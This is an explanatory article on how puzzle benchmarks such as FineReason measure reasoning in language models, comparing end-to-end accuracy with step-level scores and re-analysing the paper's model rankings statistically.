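# End-to-End Puzzle Accuracy and Intermediate-Step Evaluation as Measures of Reasoning in Language Models

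## The puzzles, the search for a solution and the 2025 study behind the question

Researchers often test the reasoning of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving them puzzles. The usual score is *end-to-end accuracy*, the share of puzzles for which a model's complete final answer is correct. A Sudoku with one wrong digit counts the same as a blank grid. The alternative is a *step score*, which is based on single steps or positions within a puzzle rather than the final answer. For example, a tester might show a model a half-filled Sudoku and ask whether it can still be solved.

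In *FineReason*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored six models end to end on four kinds of puzzle. The models' ranking changed from one kind of puzzle to the next, and the paper proposed scoring the intermediate steps as a remedy. Whether that is a good remedy depends largely on how the puzzles break into steps.

### The four puzzles

A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid with some digits already in place. The solver fills the empty cells so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A well-made Sudoku has only one solution.

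A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links between some of them. In graph coloring, the solver gives every vertex a color so that no two linked vertices match, using at most a stated number of colors. Three vertices that all link to one another need three colors, so the puzzle is impossible with only two. The graphs in FineReason are much larger, and one has 24 vertices and a limit of eight colors.

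In the Game of 24, the solver gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. People in Shanghai have played it with cards since the 1960s.

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses written clues to match items from several categories. In one example from FineReason, each of a Dr. Finklestein's four appointment times must be matched with one patient name, one ailment and one insurer. No item may appear twice, and there are eight clues, such as "the patient suffering from back pain has an appointment 2 hours before Guy".

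For all four puzzles, a short program can check any position against the rules, and Chen and colleagues wrote such checks for each. The grid puzzles were the hardest to write checks for because their rules are English sentences. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, translated these clues into code, and people then verified the translations by hand.

### States, dead ends and backtracking

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. A *state* is a position in the puzzle, partly or fully worked out, and the starting state here is the four numbers. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of one operation on them, so after three moves a single number remains.

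Suppose the solver begins with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The solver can then use 10 − 4 = 6 to leave 4 and 6, and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. The state 4, 4, 10 is therefore a *solvable state*, meaning the solver can still reach at least one correct solution from it. A wrong move from a solvable state can lose the solution. For example, adding the two fours would leave 8 and 10, which cannot make 24.

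Suppose instead that the solver begins with 10 − 9 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 13. The arithmetic is right and the move is legal, but the closest results to 24 that these three numbers can make are 18 and 39. This is a *dead end*, a state from which no solution is reachable. The only way out is *backtracking*, which means undoing a move to return to an earlier state. Here the solver takes back the subtraction, restoring 4, 9, 10 and 13, and tries something else.

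```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 13 − 9 = 4   leaves 4, 4, 10    solvable
│   ├── 10 − 4 = 6   leaves 4, 6    solvable (4 × 6 = 24)
│   └── 4 + 4 = 8    leaves 8, 10   dead end
└── 10 − 9 = 1   leaves 1, 4, 13    dead end
```

The sketch shows a small part of the puzzle's *search tree*, which consists of all the states reachable from the starting position, each joined to the states one move away. The sketch leaves out other routes to the answer, such as 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). As Yao and colleagues recount, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their collaborators in the 1950s described human problem solving as a search through such a tree.

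Depth-first search explores the tree systematically by following one line of moves as far as it goes, stepping back to the last state that still has an untried move, and continuing from there. Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on every puzzle until no valid states remained. This let them label each state without judging how promising it looked: a state was solvable if the part of the tree below it contained a solution, and unsolvable if it did not.

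When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its working for the Game of 24, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first of the three operations.

Sudoku also has dead ends, and they can be hard to see. One position in Chen and colleagues' appendix has ten empty cells, all in the bottom two rows. Writing a 1 in the third cell of the eighth row breaks no rule, since that row, column and box have no other 1. But the sixth column already holds every digit except 1, and its one empty cell is also in the eighth row. That cell now has no legal digit, so nobody can complete the grid. In a Sudoku with a single solution, any wrong digit creates a dead end immediately, although the contradiction may not appear until many moves later.

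### How large the trees are

The tree for the Game of 24 is small enough to count. Four numbers form six pairs. Each pair has up to six results, namely one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients, because 13 − 9 and 9 − 13 are different moves. That makes 36 possible first moves. Three numbers form three pairs, hence 18 second moves, and the last two numbers allow six. The number of complete sequences is at most

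36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888.

Many of these are duplicates. For instance, the solver can work out 13 − 9 before or after 10 − 4 and get the same result.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give the lower figure of 1,152 for Countdown, a version of the same game in which the target can be any whole number. They count four operations per pair and ignore the order of the two numbers, which gives 24 × 12 × 4. On either count, a computer can search the whole tree almost instantly, and no sequence is longer than three moves.

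In Sudoku, the depth of the tree is the number of empty cells, because each move fills one. Chen and colleagues print a starting grid with 47 empty cells, and Qin and colleagues put the figure at 50 to 60 for hard puzzles. If each of 47 cells had only two candidates and nothing ruled any out, there would be 2⁴⁷ ways to fill the grid, or about 140 trillion. In practice, solvers have fewer possibilities to try, because each digit they place rules out candidates elsewhere and they can often deduce a cell without guessing. Qin and colleagues used a program that applied seven standard human techniques before each guess and solved 98% of three million Sudokus. Even so, solving a Sudoku takes about fifty correct placements, compared with three correct operations in the Game of 24.

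This difference in depth can affect which way of solving works best. Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Countdown and on Sudoku. Some learned from complete records of a search, including dead ends and backtracking. Others saw only correct solutions, and at test time they made many independent attempts at each puzzle. For the same amount of computation, the models that had learned to backtrack did better on Sudoku and worse on Countdown. When the researchers chained two Countdown puzzles together to make a deeper tree, the disadvantage of backtracking shrank and in some cases reversed. Making the Sudokus shallower reduced the advantage of backtracking for a model with 38 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the result for one with 17 million was unclear. Commercial models are much larger, so the finding may not apply directly to them. Still,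 it is a reason not to treat the two puzzles as interchangeable tests of one skill.

### Reasoning models and general-purpose models

A language model produces its output one small piece of text at a time. Given a puzzle, it can answer straight away or first write out some working, called the *reasoning trace*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI announced an early example, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company taught o1 to make productive use of its working through large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful output. A *general-purpose model*, such as GPT-4o, has not had this training. It can still write a trace on request, though typically a shorter one, and Chen and colleagues asked all six of their models to work step by step.

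A trace can contain a search. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote out whole search trees for Countdown as text, listing the states in the order a search program visited them, and trained a model on the result. Commercial reasoning models do not normally write in such a regular format, but when a model tries 10 − 9, gets stuck and starts again from the four numbers, its trace still describes a path through such a tree.

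### FineReason

FineReason is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Its nine authors, led by Guizhen Chen, worked at the DAMO Academy (a research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba), Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Hupan Lab in Hangzhou. They released a first version on February 27, 2025, and presented the work that July in Vienna at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

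The benchmark draws on 250 puzzles:

| Puzzle | One move forward | Example from the paper | Number of puzzles | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Write one digit in an empty cell | 47 empty cells | 51 | The data-sharing site Kaggle |
| Graph coloring | Color one vertex | 24 vertices, 8 colors | 51 | Randomly generated graphs |
| Game of 24 | Combine two numbers | 4 numbers | 98 | Yao and colleagues |
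| Logic grid puzzles | Fill in what one clue dictates | 4 appointments, 8 clues | 50 | An earlier research dataset |

A move back undoes one such move. In the grid puzzles, one clue may settle several things, so a single move can fill several cells. A clue may also apply in more than one way. In the Finklestein puzzle, for example, one of the two patients in clue 8 has the 11:00 appointment and the other is Billy, but the clue doesn't specify which is which, so the tree branches there.

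Chen and colleagues drew 500 states per kind of puzzle from the search trees, 2,000 in all, for each of two step tests. In *state checking*, a model has to determine whether a given state is solvable. In *state transition*, it has to give the next single move, forward or back. The researchers also added puzzle steps of this kind to the mathematics problems on which they trained a small reasoning model. This raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 82.3% to 87.4%. That result is about training and does not show how well the steps measure a model's reasoning.

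Two of the six models tested, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were reasoning models. The other four were general-purpose models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The two Gemini models matter most for the argument because one is the reasoning counterpart of the other.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had higher end-to-end accuracy than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on Sudoku and the Game of 24 but lower accuracy on graph coloring and grid puzzles. Chen and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and concluded that end-to-end puzzle solving alone "may not be a reliable metric" for reasoning and that the field needs more granular tests.

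Newer models have since superseded all six. GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out, and an October 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o. The scores in FineReason are therefore no guide to what current models can do. The argument about measurement still applies, because anyone who tests a new model on puzzles has to choose between counting finished answers and scoring the steps.

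## What end-to-end accuracy measures

For a test of N puzzles,

end-to-end accuracy = (number of puzzles with a complete and correct final answer) ÷ N.

On FineReason's 51 Sudokus, a model's score can only move in jumps of about two percentage points.

### Partial credit

An alternative is to give credit for the parts of an answer that are right. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles about the residents of two to six houses and attributes such as their favorite drinks. It reported puzzle-level accuracy, which is the same as end-to-end accuracy, and cell-level accuracy, the share of cells in the solution tables that a model filled correctly. Cell-level accuracy doesn't score the intermediate steps, because it grades only the finished table.

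Cell accuracy is often the higher of the two. In June 2026 the top entry on the ZebraLogic leaderboard was OpenAI's o3-mini, with 91.7% of puzzles and 95.7% of cells, according to Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. But the two scores can also rank models differently. In Lin and colleagues' own results, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and filled 78.7% of the cells correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 78.7% of the puzzles and got 80.5% of the cells. (The researchers ran o1 three times and kept its best result, which may account for some of its lead in puzzles.)

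o1's cell accuracy is lower than its puzzle accuracy, even though every solved puzzle has all its cells right. This is probably because large grids count for more in cell accuracy. The 200 puzzles in the largest size group make up 20% of the test but contain 36% of its cells. o1 solved 42.5% of those puzzles and R1 solved 28.5%, so R1 must have ​achieved its higher cell accuracy by getting more cells right in the puzzles it failed. Whether that makes R1 the better reasoner depends on how much credit a nearly correct table should get.

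Partial credit also needs a sensible unit, and not every puzzle has one. In a Sudoku with 47 empty cells, a model that only copied the starting grid would get 34 of the 81 cells right, or 42%, unless the tester excluded the given digits. In graph coloring, the colors are interchangeable, so comparing an answer with a reference solution vertex by vertex would mark some correct answers wrong. Counting the links whose two ends differ in color avoids this problem. With eight colors, though, a random coloring satisfies seven-eighths of the links on average, so a score of 80%, which could be excellent on another kind of puzzle, would be worse than guessing. The Game of 24 has no natural unit, because an expression that equals 23 need not be any closer to a solution than one that equals 5.

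### Reliability and validity

Chen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end puzzle solving may not be a reliable metric, but they did not define "reliable." In everyday English, the word covers both reliability and validity, which measurement specialists distinguish. *Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are across repeated tests or equivalent items. *Validity* is how well it measures what people say it measures. Counting the letters in a model's answers, for example, would be highly reliable but would not be a valid measure of reasoning.

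A program grades the puzzles in FineReason, so scores do not depend on who grades them. Scores can still vary with the selection of puzzles and between runs, since the model may answer the same puzzle differently each time. A tester could check how reliable a Sudoku score is by running the same Sudokus again or drawing a second batch from the same source. Comparing Sudoku with the Game of 24 would not test this, because the two differ too much in depth to count as equivalent items.

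A ranking that changes from one puzzle to the other is therefore mainly a validity problem, because it casts doubt on whether each score measures one general ability called reasoning. Chen and colleagues' objection that a model can reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning also concerns validity. Using more puzzles and repeated runs improves reliability, but it doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

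### From single steps to finished puzzles

Much of the behavior of end-to-end accuracy follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a puzzle takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent of one another and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance that the first two steps are both right is p × p, and the chance that all n are right is

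success = pⁿ.

Here are the results for two models, one with a step accuracy of 0.97 and the other with 0.99:

| Number of steps | Success at p = 0.97 | Success at p = 0.99 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Game of 24) | 91% | 97% | 6 points |
| 50 (roughly a Sudoku) | 22% | 61% | 39 points |
| 500 | about 1 in 4 million | 0.7% | under 1 point |

With three steps, both models score close to the maximum, and a test with few puzzles might not distinguish them. With 50 steps, the same small difference in step accuracy produces a very large difference in score. With 500 steps, both models score close to zero. On a test of 51 such puzzles, the better model would have a 71% chance of solving none, in which case the two would look identical.

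A puzzle's length can widen or narrow the gap between two models' accuracies, but it cannot reverse their order, because the model with the higher p has the higher pⁿ for any n. If one model is better at Sudoku and the other at the Game of 24, then on this account step accuracy must vary between puzzles.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. For a required success rate s, the number of steps is about

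H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

With a step accuracy of 0.97, a model can take about 23 steps before its chance of completing them all correctly falls to 50%. At 0.99 it can take about 69 steps, and at 0.999 about 693. Gains that look negligible on a test of single steps can therefore determine whether a model finishes a long puzzle.

The same arithmetic was central to an earlier argument about sudden jumps in ability. Researchers had reported that large models could do things that smaller ones apparently could not do at all. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. They scored the answers of GPT-3-family models to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, ability seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. When they instead counted how many pieces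 of each answer were wrong, the same answers showed smooth improvement. They also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance once the test had enough questions to detect it.

A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps but that other discontinuities remain. Still, a sharp fall in end-to-end accuracy is weak evidence of a sharp change in the model. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model doing genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But end-to-end accuracy can also collapse while step accuracy stays constant, as in the Tower of Hanoi, one of their nine puzzles. The solver moves a stack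 of disks between pegs, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and nine take at least 511. At a constant step accuracy of 0.99, success would drop from 73% with five disks to 0.6% with nine.

### When models correct themselves

The formula pⁿ assumes that any error is fatal, but a reasoning model may notice a mistake and backtrack. Suppose it catches and repairs a share c of its errors. A step then ends up wrong only if the model makes an error and also misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The chance of finishing becomes

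success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, a model solves a 50-step puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 61% if it corrects no errors. A model with a step accuracy of only 0.97 that repairs 90% of its errors would solve 86% of these puzzles, well ahead of a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 that repairs none. Scoring only the first attempt at each step would rank these two models the other way around. End-to-end accuracy reflects both step accuracy and error correction but does not separate them.

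A model that checks its work can also change a correct step to a wrong one. If it does this to a share f of its correct steps, the chance that a step ends up right falls by p × f. If the model with p = 0.99 and c = 0.9 spoils 1% of its correct steps, its chance of success over 50 steps drops from 95% to 58%, slightly below the 61% it would have without checking.

Something similar happened with GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, in one of several earlier self-correction experiments collected in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 solved 16% of a set of graph coloring problems at first, but only 2% after it reviewed its own answers. With feedback from a sound outside checker, it solved 38%. The result is weak evidence about current reasoning models, but it does show that the benefit of revising an answer depends on how well the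 answer is judged.

### Where independence fails

Real steps are not independent, so pⁿ can be too high or too low. Sinha and colleagues found a case where it is too high. They gave models a list assigning a number to each of 100 common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information and the plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the plan, and they were not allowed to write any working. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every turn right fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

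Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models became more likely to get later turns wrong, even though a wrong total did not make the next addition harder. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not show it. Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, then among the strongest, added 2,176 numbers in one turn with a success rate of at least 80%. By the formula, that corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

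In other cases pⁿ underestimates end-to-end accuracy, because errors tend to cluster in certain puzzles. For example, a model that never errs on half of its 50-step puzzles and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half would have an average step accuracy of 0.99. pⁿ would then be 61%, but the model would solve 68% of the puzzles, because its errors all fall in the harder half and so affect fewer puzzles than if they were spread evenly.

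In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logic problems, including Knights and Knaves, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Their best scores were 93.1% of puzzles fully solved and 96.1% of people correctly identified. If errors about different people were independent, 96.1% accuracy per person would give only 92.3% of puzzles solved with two people in each, and less with more. The higher puzzle score suggests that errors cluster in the same puzzles, which is unsurprising because the statements refer to one another and a mistake about one person easily leads to a mistake about the next.

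The steps of a puzzle also differ in difficulty, since the solver usually has fewer moves to choose from near the end than at the start. For these reasons, taking the fiftieth root of a model's Sudoku score does not give its step accuracy. The formula is most useful for showing how much the score can change when step accuracy changes only slightly.

### What a correct answer proves

The objection that a right answer can come from bad reasoning is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average. Puzzles are different because anyone can check a finished answer using only the puzzle itself. A reader can compare a completed Sudoku with the rules and starting digits, or work out that (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) equals 24, without an answer key. The same is true of a colored graph or a completed logic grid.

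The chance of guessing the solution depends on the size of the puzzle. For a Sudoku with 47 empty cells and only two candidates in each, it is about one in 140 trillion. In the Finklestein puzzle from FineReason, there are 4! × 4! × 4! = 13,824 ways to assign the patients, ailments and insurers to the four appointments, and the clues are meant to leave only one. In the Game of 24, even if 30 of the 3,888 possible sequences led to 24, a model choosing at random would succeed less than 1% of the time. Guessing works more often on very small puzzles. The smallest in ZebraLogic, with two houses and two attributes, have only four possible tables. ZebraLogic tests models on 40 puzzles of that size, and random guessing would solve ten of them on average.

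A model can get a right answer in several ways besides luck. It may have seen the puzzle or its solution in training. It may have tried possibilities until something worked, which is feasible in the Game of 24 for a model that writes a long trace. Or it may have made a mistake that didn't affect the answer. For instance, a model could write that no solution to 4, 9, 10 and 13 begins with an addition, which is false, and then find (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Cai and colleagues make the same criticism of outcome scores in general, adding that errors in a chain of reasoning sometimes cancel out. Errors can't cancel in quite that way in a Sudoku, because a wrong digit in the finished grid always breaks a rule. The model has to replace the wrong digit to solve the puzzle, even if its reason for replacing it is bad.

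How much this matters depends on what one means by reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define it as a sequence of valid moves from the starting position to the goal, in which every intermediate step has to obey the rules. A correct puzzle answer establishes much of what that definition requires, because it guarantees that a valid path to the answer exists, though not that the model took that path. The expression (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) records three valid operations. A completed Sudoku doesn't record the order in which the model filled the cells, but any order would be valid, because removing any of the added digits from a correct grid leaves a legal and solvable state.

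End-to-end accuracy measures whether a model can find solutions. Different processes can lead to the same solution, so learning how the model finds them, perhaps to predict what it will do on an unfamiliar problem, requires further evidence. Large, newly generated puzzles make it implausible that the model succeeded by luck or by remembering the particular puzzle, but a correct answer could still come from either a chain of sound deductions or a long and untidy search.

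Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. A model may fail a Sudoku because it lacks a workable method, or because it made one mistake in fifty placements. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their running-total test supports this to the extent that models failed it even when given the plan. But a Sudoku solver must also find the plan, so the final score does not show whether planning or execution failed.

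### The case for counting finished answers

End-to-end accuracy still has considerable advantages. It takes little work to measure, because a short program can check any number of answers, while labeling every state in a search tree requires a full search of each puzzle. Lin and colleagues point out that puzzles of the ZebraLogic type are NP-complete, which means that a computer can verify a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. The score is also objective, and testers do not have to decide what counts as a step or how a good solver would proceed.

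Some evidence also supports the validity of end-to-end accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that their ranking of models broadly agreed with rankings on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. They took this as a sign that logical reasoning is correlated with other kinds of reasoning. A shared ability would explain the agreement, but so would the tendency of newer and larger models to do better on almost everything. Either way, the agreement is evidence against the idea that end-to-end puzzle scores are mostly noise.

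The score also measures something close to what users want. Someone who asks for a staff schedule usually cares that no one has to be in two places at once, and a single clash may make the schedule useless. All-or-nothing scoring fits that situation better than partial credit. It doesn't penalize a model for using an unusual method or for making a mistake that it later corrects.

End-to-end accuracy ignores how a model reached its answer, which is a problem when the aim is to measure the model's own reasoning. Skaisgiris and colleagues gave the ZebraLogic puzzles to a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, limiting the length of its output, and it solved 70.9% by itself. They then had the same model translate the clues into a formal description, passed this to a conventional solver program, and let the model revise the description when the solver found no solution or more than one.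 The score rose to 95.0%. This is an improvement for someone who only needs correct answers, but a tester who wants to measure unaided reasoning has to rule out such help beforehand, because the same score could be reached with or without it. Chen and colleagues tried to rule it out by including the instruction "Do not solve using programming" in their prompts.

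## The model rankings that disagreed from puzzle to puzzle

Chen and colleagues based their case against end-to-end accuracy on one small table, which they called preliminary. The version below adds the number of puzzles used to calculate each percentage and a last column with the simple average of the four percentages.

| Model | Sudoku (51 puzzles) | Graph coloring (51) | Game of 24 (98) | Grid puzzles (46) | Average |
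|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0% (0) | 78.4% (40) | 54.1% (53) | 45.7% (21) | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0% (0) | 80.4% (41) | 48.0% (47) | 34.8% (16) | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.9% (3) | 35.3% (18) | 83.7% (82) | 10.9% (5) | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0% (0) | 7.8% (4) | 15.3% (15) | 2.2% (1) | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0% (0) | 2.0% (1) | 17.3% (17) | 4.4% (2) | 5.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% (0) | 3.9% (2) | 3.1% (3) | 2.2% (1) | 2.3% |

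The February 2025 preprint has no Sudoku score for o1, but the version in the ACL proceedings gives it as 0%. The appendix lists 50 grid puzzles, but the scores aren't all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 puzzles. They fit 46 puzzles, apart from Qwen's 4.4%, which would be 2 out of 45. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Almost every percentage in the table matches a whole number of puzzles, which suggests each model had a single run.

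Chen and colleagues' objection concerns the two Gemini models, Flash and its reasoning counterpart Flash Thinking, which change places from puzzle to puzzle. The paper moves from there to its conclusion in a single sentence, but the argument seems to need three premises:

1. Flash Thinking reasons better than Flash.
2. A reliable measure of reasoning would put the better reasoner ahead on every kind of puzzle.
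3. End-to-end accuracy does not put Flash Thinking ahead on every kind of puzzle.

If all three are true, end-to-end accuracy is not a reliable measure of reasoning in the sense that the second premise gives the word.

### How much of the disagreement could be chance

A score from 51 puzzles is a rough estimate, so the next table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each Gemini score. This is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the number of successes. The last column uses Fisher's exact test to show how often a gap at least this large would arise if the two models were equally good and the successes were split between them at random.

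| Puzzle | Flash | Flash Thinking | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3 of 51 (2–16%) | 0 of 51 (0–7%) | 0.24 |
| Graph coloring | 18 of 51 (24–49%) | 41 of 51 (68–89%) | 0.000007 |
| Game of 24 | 82 of 98 (75–90%) | 47 of 98 (38–58%) | 0.0000002 |
| Grid puzzles | 5 of 46 (5–23%) | 16 of 46 (23–49%) | 0.012 |

The Sudoku reversal comes from Flash solving three puzzles and Flash Thinking solving none. If three successes were distributed at random among the two models' 102 attempts, all three would go to the same model 24% of the time. If Flash Thinking still solved none, Flash would have had to solve six for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five of the six models solved no Sudokus, so these puzzles were too hard to rank the models.

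The Game of 24 reversal is too large to be luck. Fisher's test treats the two models' puzzles as separate samples, but both models attempted the same 98. A better test would look only at the puzzles that one model solved and the other missed. The paper doesn't give results puzzle by puzzle, but the totals are enough to work out the least favorable case for Flash, in which Flash Thinking solved all 16 of the puzzles that Flash missed. Flash would then have solved 51 that Flash Thinking missed, and a split as uneven as 51 to 16 would come up by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

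So the third premise is true, but it rests on one puzzle and not two.

The disagreement among all six models shrinks in the same way. Five of the 15 pairs of models change order somewhere in the table. Three of those changes depend on very small leads on graph coloring, where Flash Thinking beat o1 by one puzzle, GPT-3.5 beat Qwen by one, and GPT-4o beat Qwen by three. The other two pairs involve Flash, which beat both o1 and Flash Thinking on the Game of 24 but lost clearly to both on graph coloring and grid puzzles. Without Flash's 82 out of 98 on the Game of 24, the remaining differences in ranking would all be small enough to put down to chance.

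### Whether Flash Thinking is the better reasoner

Chen and colleagues assume that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasons better than the base version of Flash, and the assumption is reasonable. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, quotes Google's documentation as saying that the model has "stronger reasoning capabilities" than the base version. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Flash Thinking scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high school students, compared with 35.5% for the earlier Flash. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Flash Thinking scored 74.2% and Flash scored 58.6%.

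AIME and GPQA also count correct final answers. Anyone who distrusts that kind of score needs either other evidence that Flash Thinking reasons better or a reason to trust final answers in mathematics and science but not in puzzles. Such a reason is hard to find, since GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, which makes lucky guesses a bigger problem there than in the Game of 24.

FineReason's step scores favor Flash Thinking overall, but using them here would be circular, since the argument is meant to show why step scores are needed. Chen and colleagues also write that their step results match their practical experience with o1 and Flash Thinking. That experience is independent but informal evidence about how those two models compare with each other, not how either compares with Flash.

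It is also unclear which version of Flash Thinking FineReason tested, because the paper doesn't specify. Google released one version in December 2024 and another on January 21, 2025, five weeks before FineReason appeared. The scores above belong to the January version. If FineReason used the December version, the evidence that the tested model was much better than Flash is weaker.

The paper's argument therefore depends on a ranking that came from the kind of score it criticizes, though none of this makes it likely that Flash was the better reasoner overall.

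### Whether the better reasoner should win on every puzzle

This is the weakest of the three premises. Model rankings can differ between puzzles even if the measurement is sound, just as a runner can win over 100 meters and lose over 10,000. We should expect one model to win at every puzzle only if the puzzles all draw on a single ability, or on several abilities in the same proportions. FineReason's four puzzles seem to require different mixes of abilities. The Game of 24 takes three moves and a good feel for numbers. Graph coloring takes no arithmetic, but a model has to keep track of which of 24 vertices are linked and how it has colored them. A grid puzzle depends on reading English clues correctly.

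Qin and colleagues controlled what each model had learned, so their experiments are the best evidence on this point. They scored both Countdown and Sudoku end to end with no partial credit, as Chen and colleagues did. The reversal in ranking between their backtracking models and their solution-only models was not a fault in the scoring, because it depended on the depth of the search tree, as one would expect if the scores reflected a real difference between two ways of solving puzzles.

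Model rankings can change even within one kind of puzzle. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 25 easier and 25 harder Games of 24 in June 2025, running each test three times. OpenAI's o3 beat DeepSeek-R1 on the easier games, 85% to 62%, but trailed it on the harder ones, 22% to 32%. The second gap is only two or three games out of 25, so it may be due to chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy at 76%, followed by o3 at 54% and R1 at 47%.

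The same change can also lower accuracy much more on one puzzle than on another. *HardcoreLogic*, which Jingcong Liang presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, altered ten familiar puzzles in ways that models would rarely have seen in training. The average accuracy of 21 reasoning models fell from about 64% to about 35%. Among the open models, alterations that enlarged the search space lowered average accuracy by 74% on Binario (a puzzle solved by filling a grid with zeros and ones), 39% on Sudoku and 25% on Minesweeper. Because these are averages across models, they don't show whether any two models changed places in the rankings, but they make it unlikely that every puzzle measures the same thing.

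Model rankings also disagree on benchmarks other than puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 beat Flash Thinking on AIME, 79.8% to 73.3%, but lost to it on GPQA, 71.5% to 74.2%. Those gaps are small, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, also has Flash Thinking ahead of R1 on a mathematics test, 58% to 53%, and behind it on Fiction.liveBench, 53% to 69%, which tests how well models handle long texts. Few people would conclude from these reversals that counting correct answers is a bad way to grade mathematics.

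It would be easier to defend a weaker premise, that a good measure should rank better reasoners higher on average. End-to-end accuracy meets that standard, at least if every kind of puzzle counts equally. In the first table, o1 has the highest average, followed by Flash Thinking and then Flash, with the three older or weaker general-purpose models far behind. Most people would have predicted roughly this order from the models' other results.

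Which Gemini model ranks higher depends on how the puzzles are weighted. If every puzzle counts equally instead, the order flips, with Flash solving 108 of the 246 and Flash Thinking solving 104. This happens because the Game of 24 supplies 98 of the puzzles, about twice as many as any other kind. Measuring reasoning doesn't require that proportion, so a tester who reports one overall figure has to decide how much each puzzle should count.

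The table does make a good case against the narrower practice of treating one puzzle as a test of reasoning in general. Flash scored well above o1 on the Game of 24 but well below it on graph coloring. Scoring the steps of a single puzzle would not remove this problem, because it comes from the choice of puzzle. Flash also did slightly better than Flash Thinking at choosing the next move in the Game of 24.

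### Why Flash Thinking lost at the Game of 24

Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 53 of the 98 puzzles and its general-purpose GPT-4o solved 15, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that training a model to write long traces makes it worse at this puzzle.

Flash Thinking's score was also normal for a reasoning model of the time. It was close to o1's, and o1 did similarly well in *PEA* (2025), where it solved 60 of 100 of the hardest puzzles from the collection of Yao and colleagues when asked to reason step by step. Flash's score was the unusual one, since none of the other general-purpose models in FineReason got above 17.3%.

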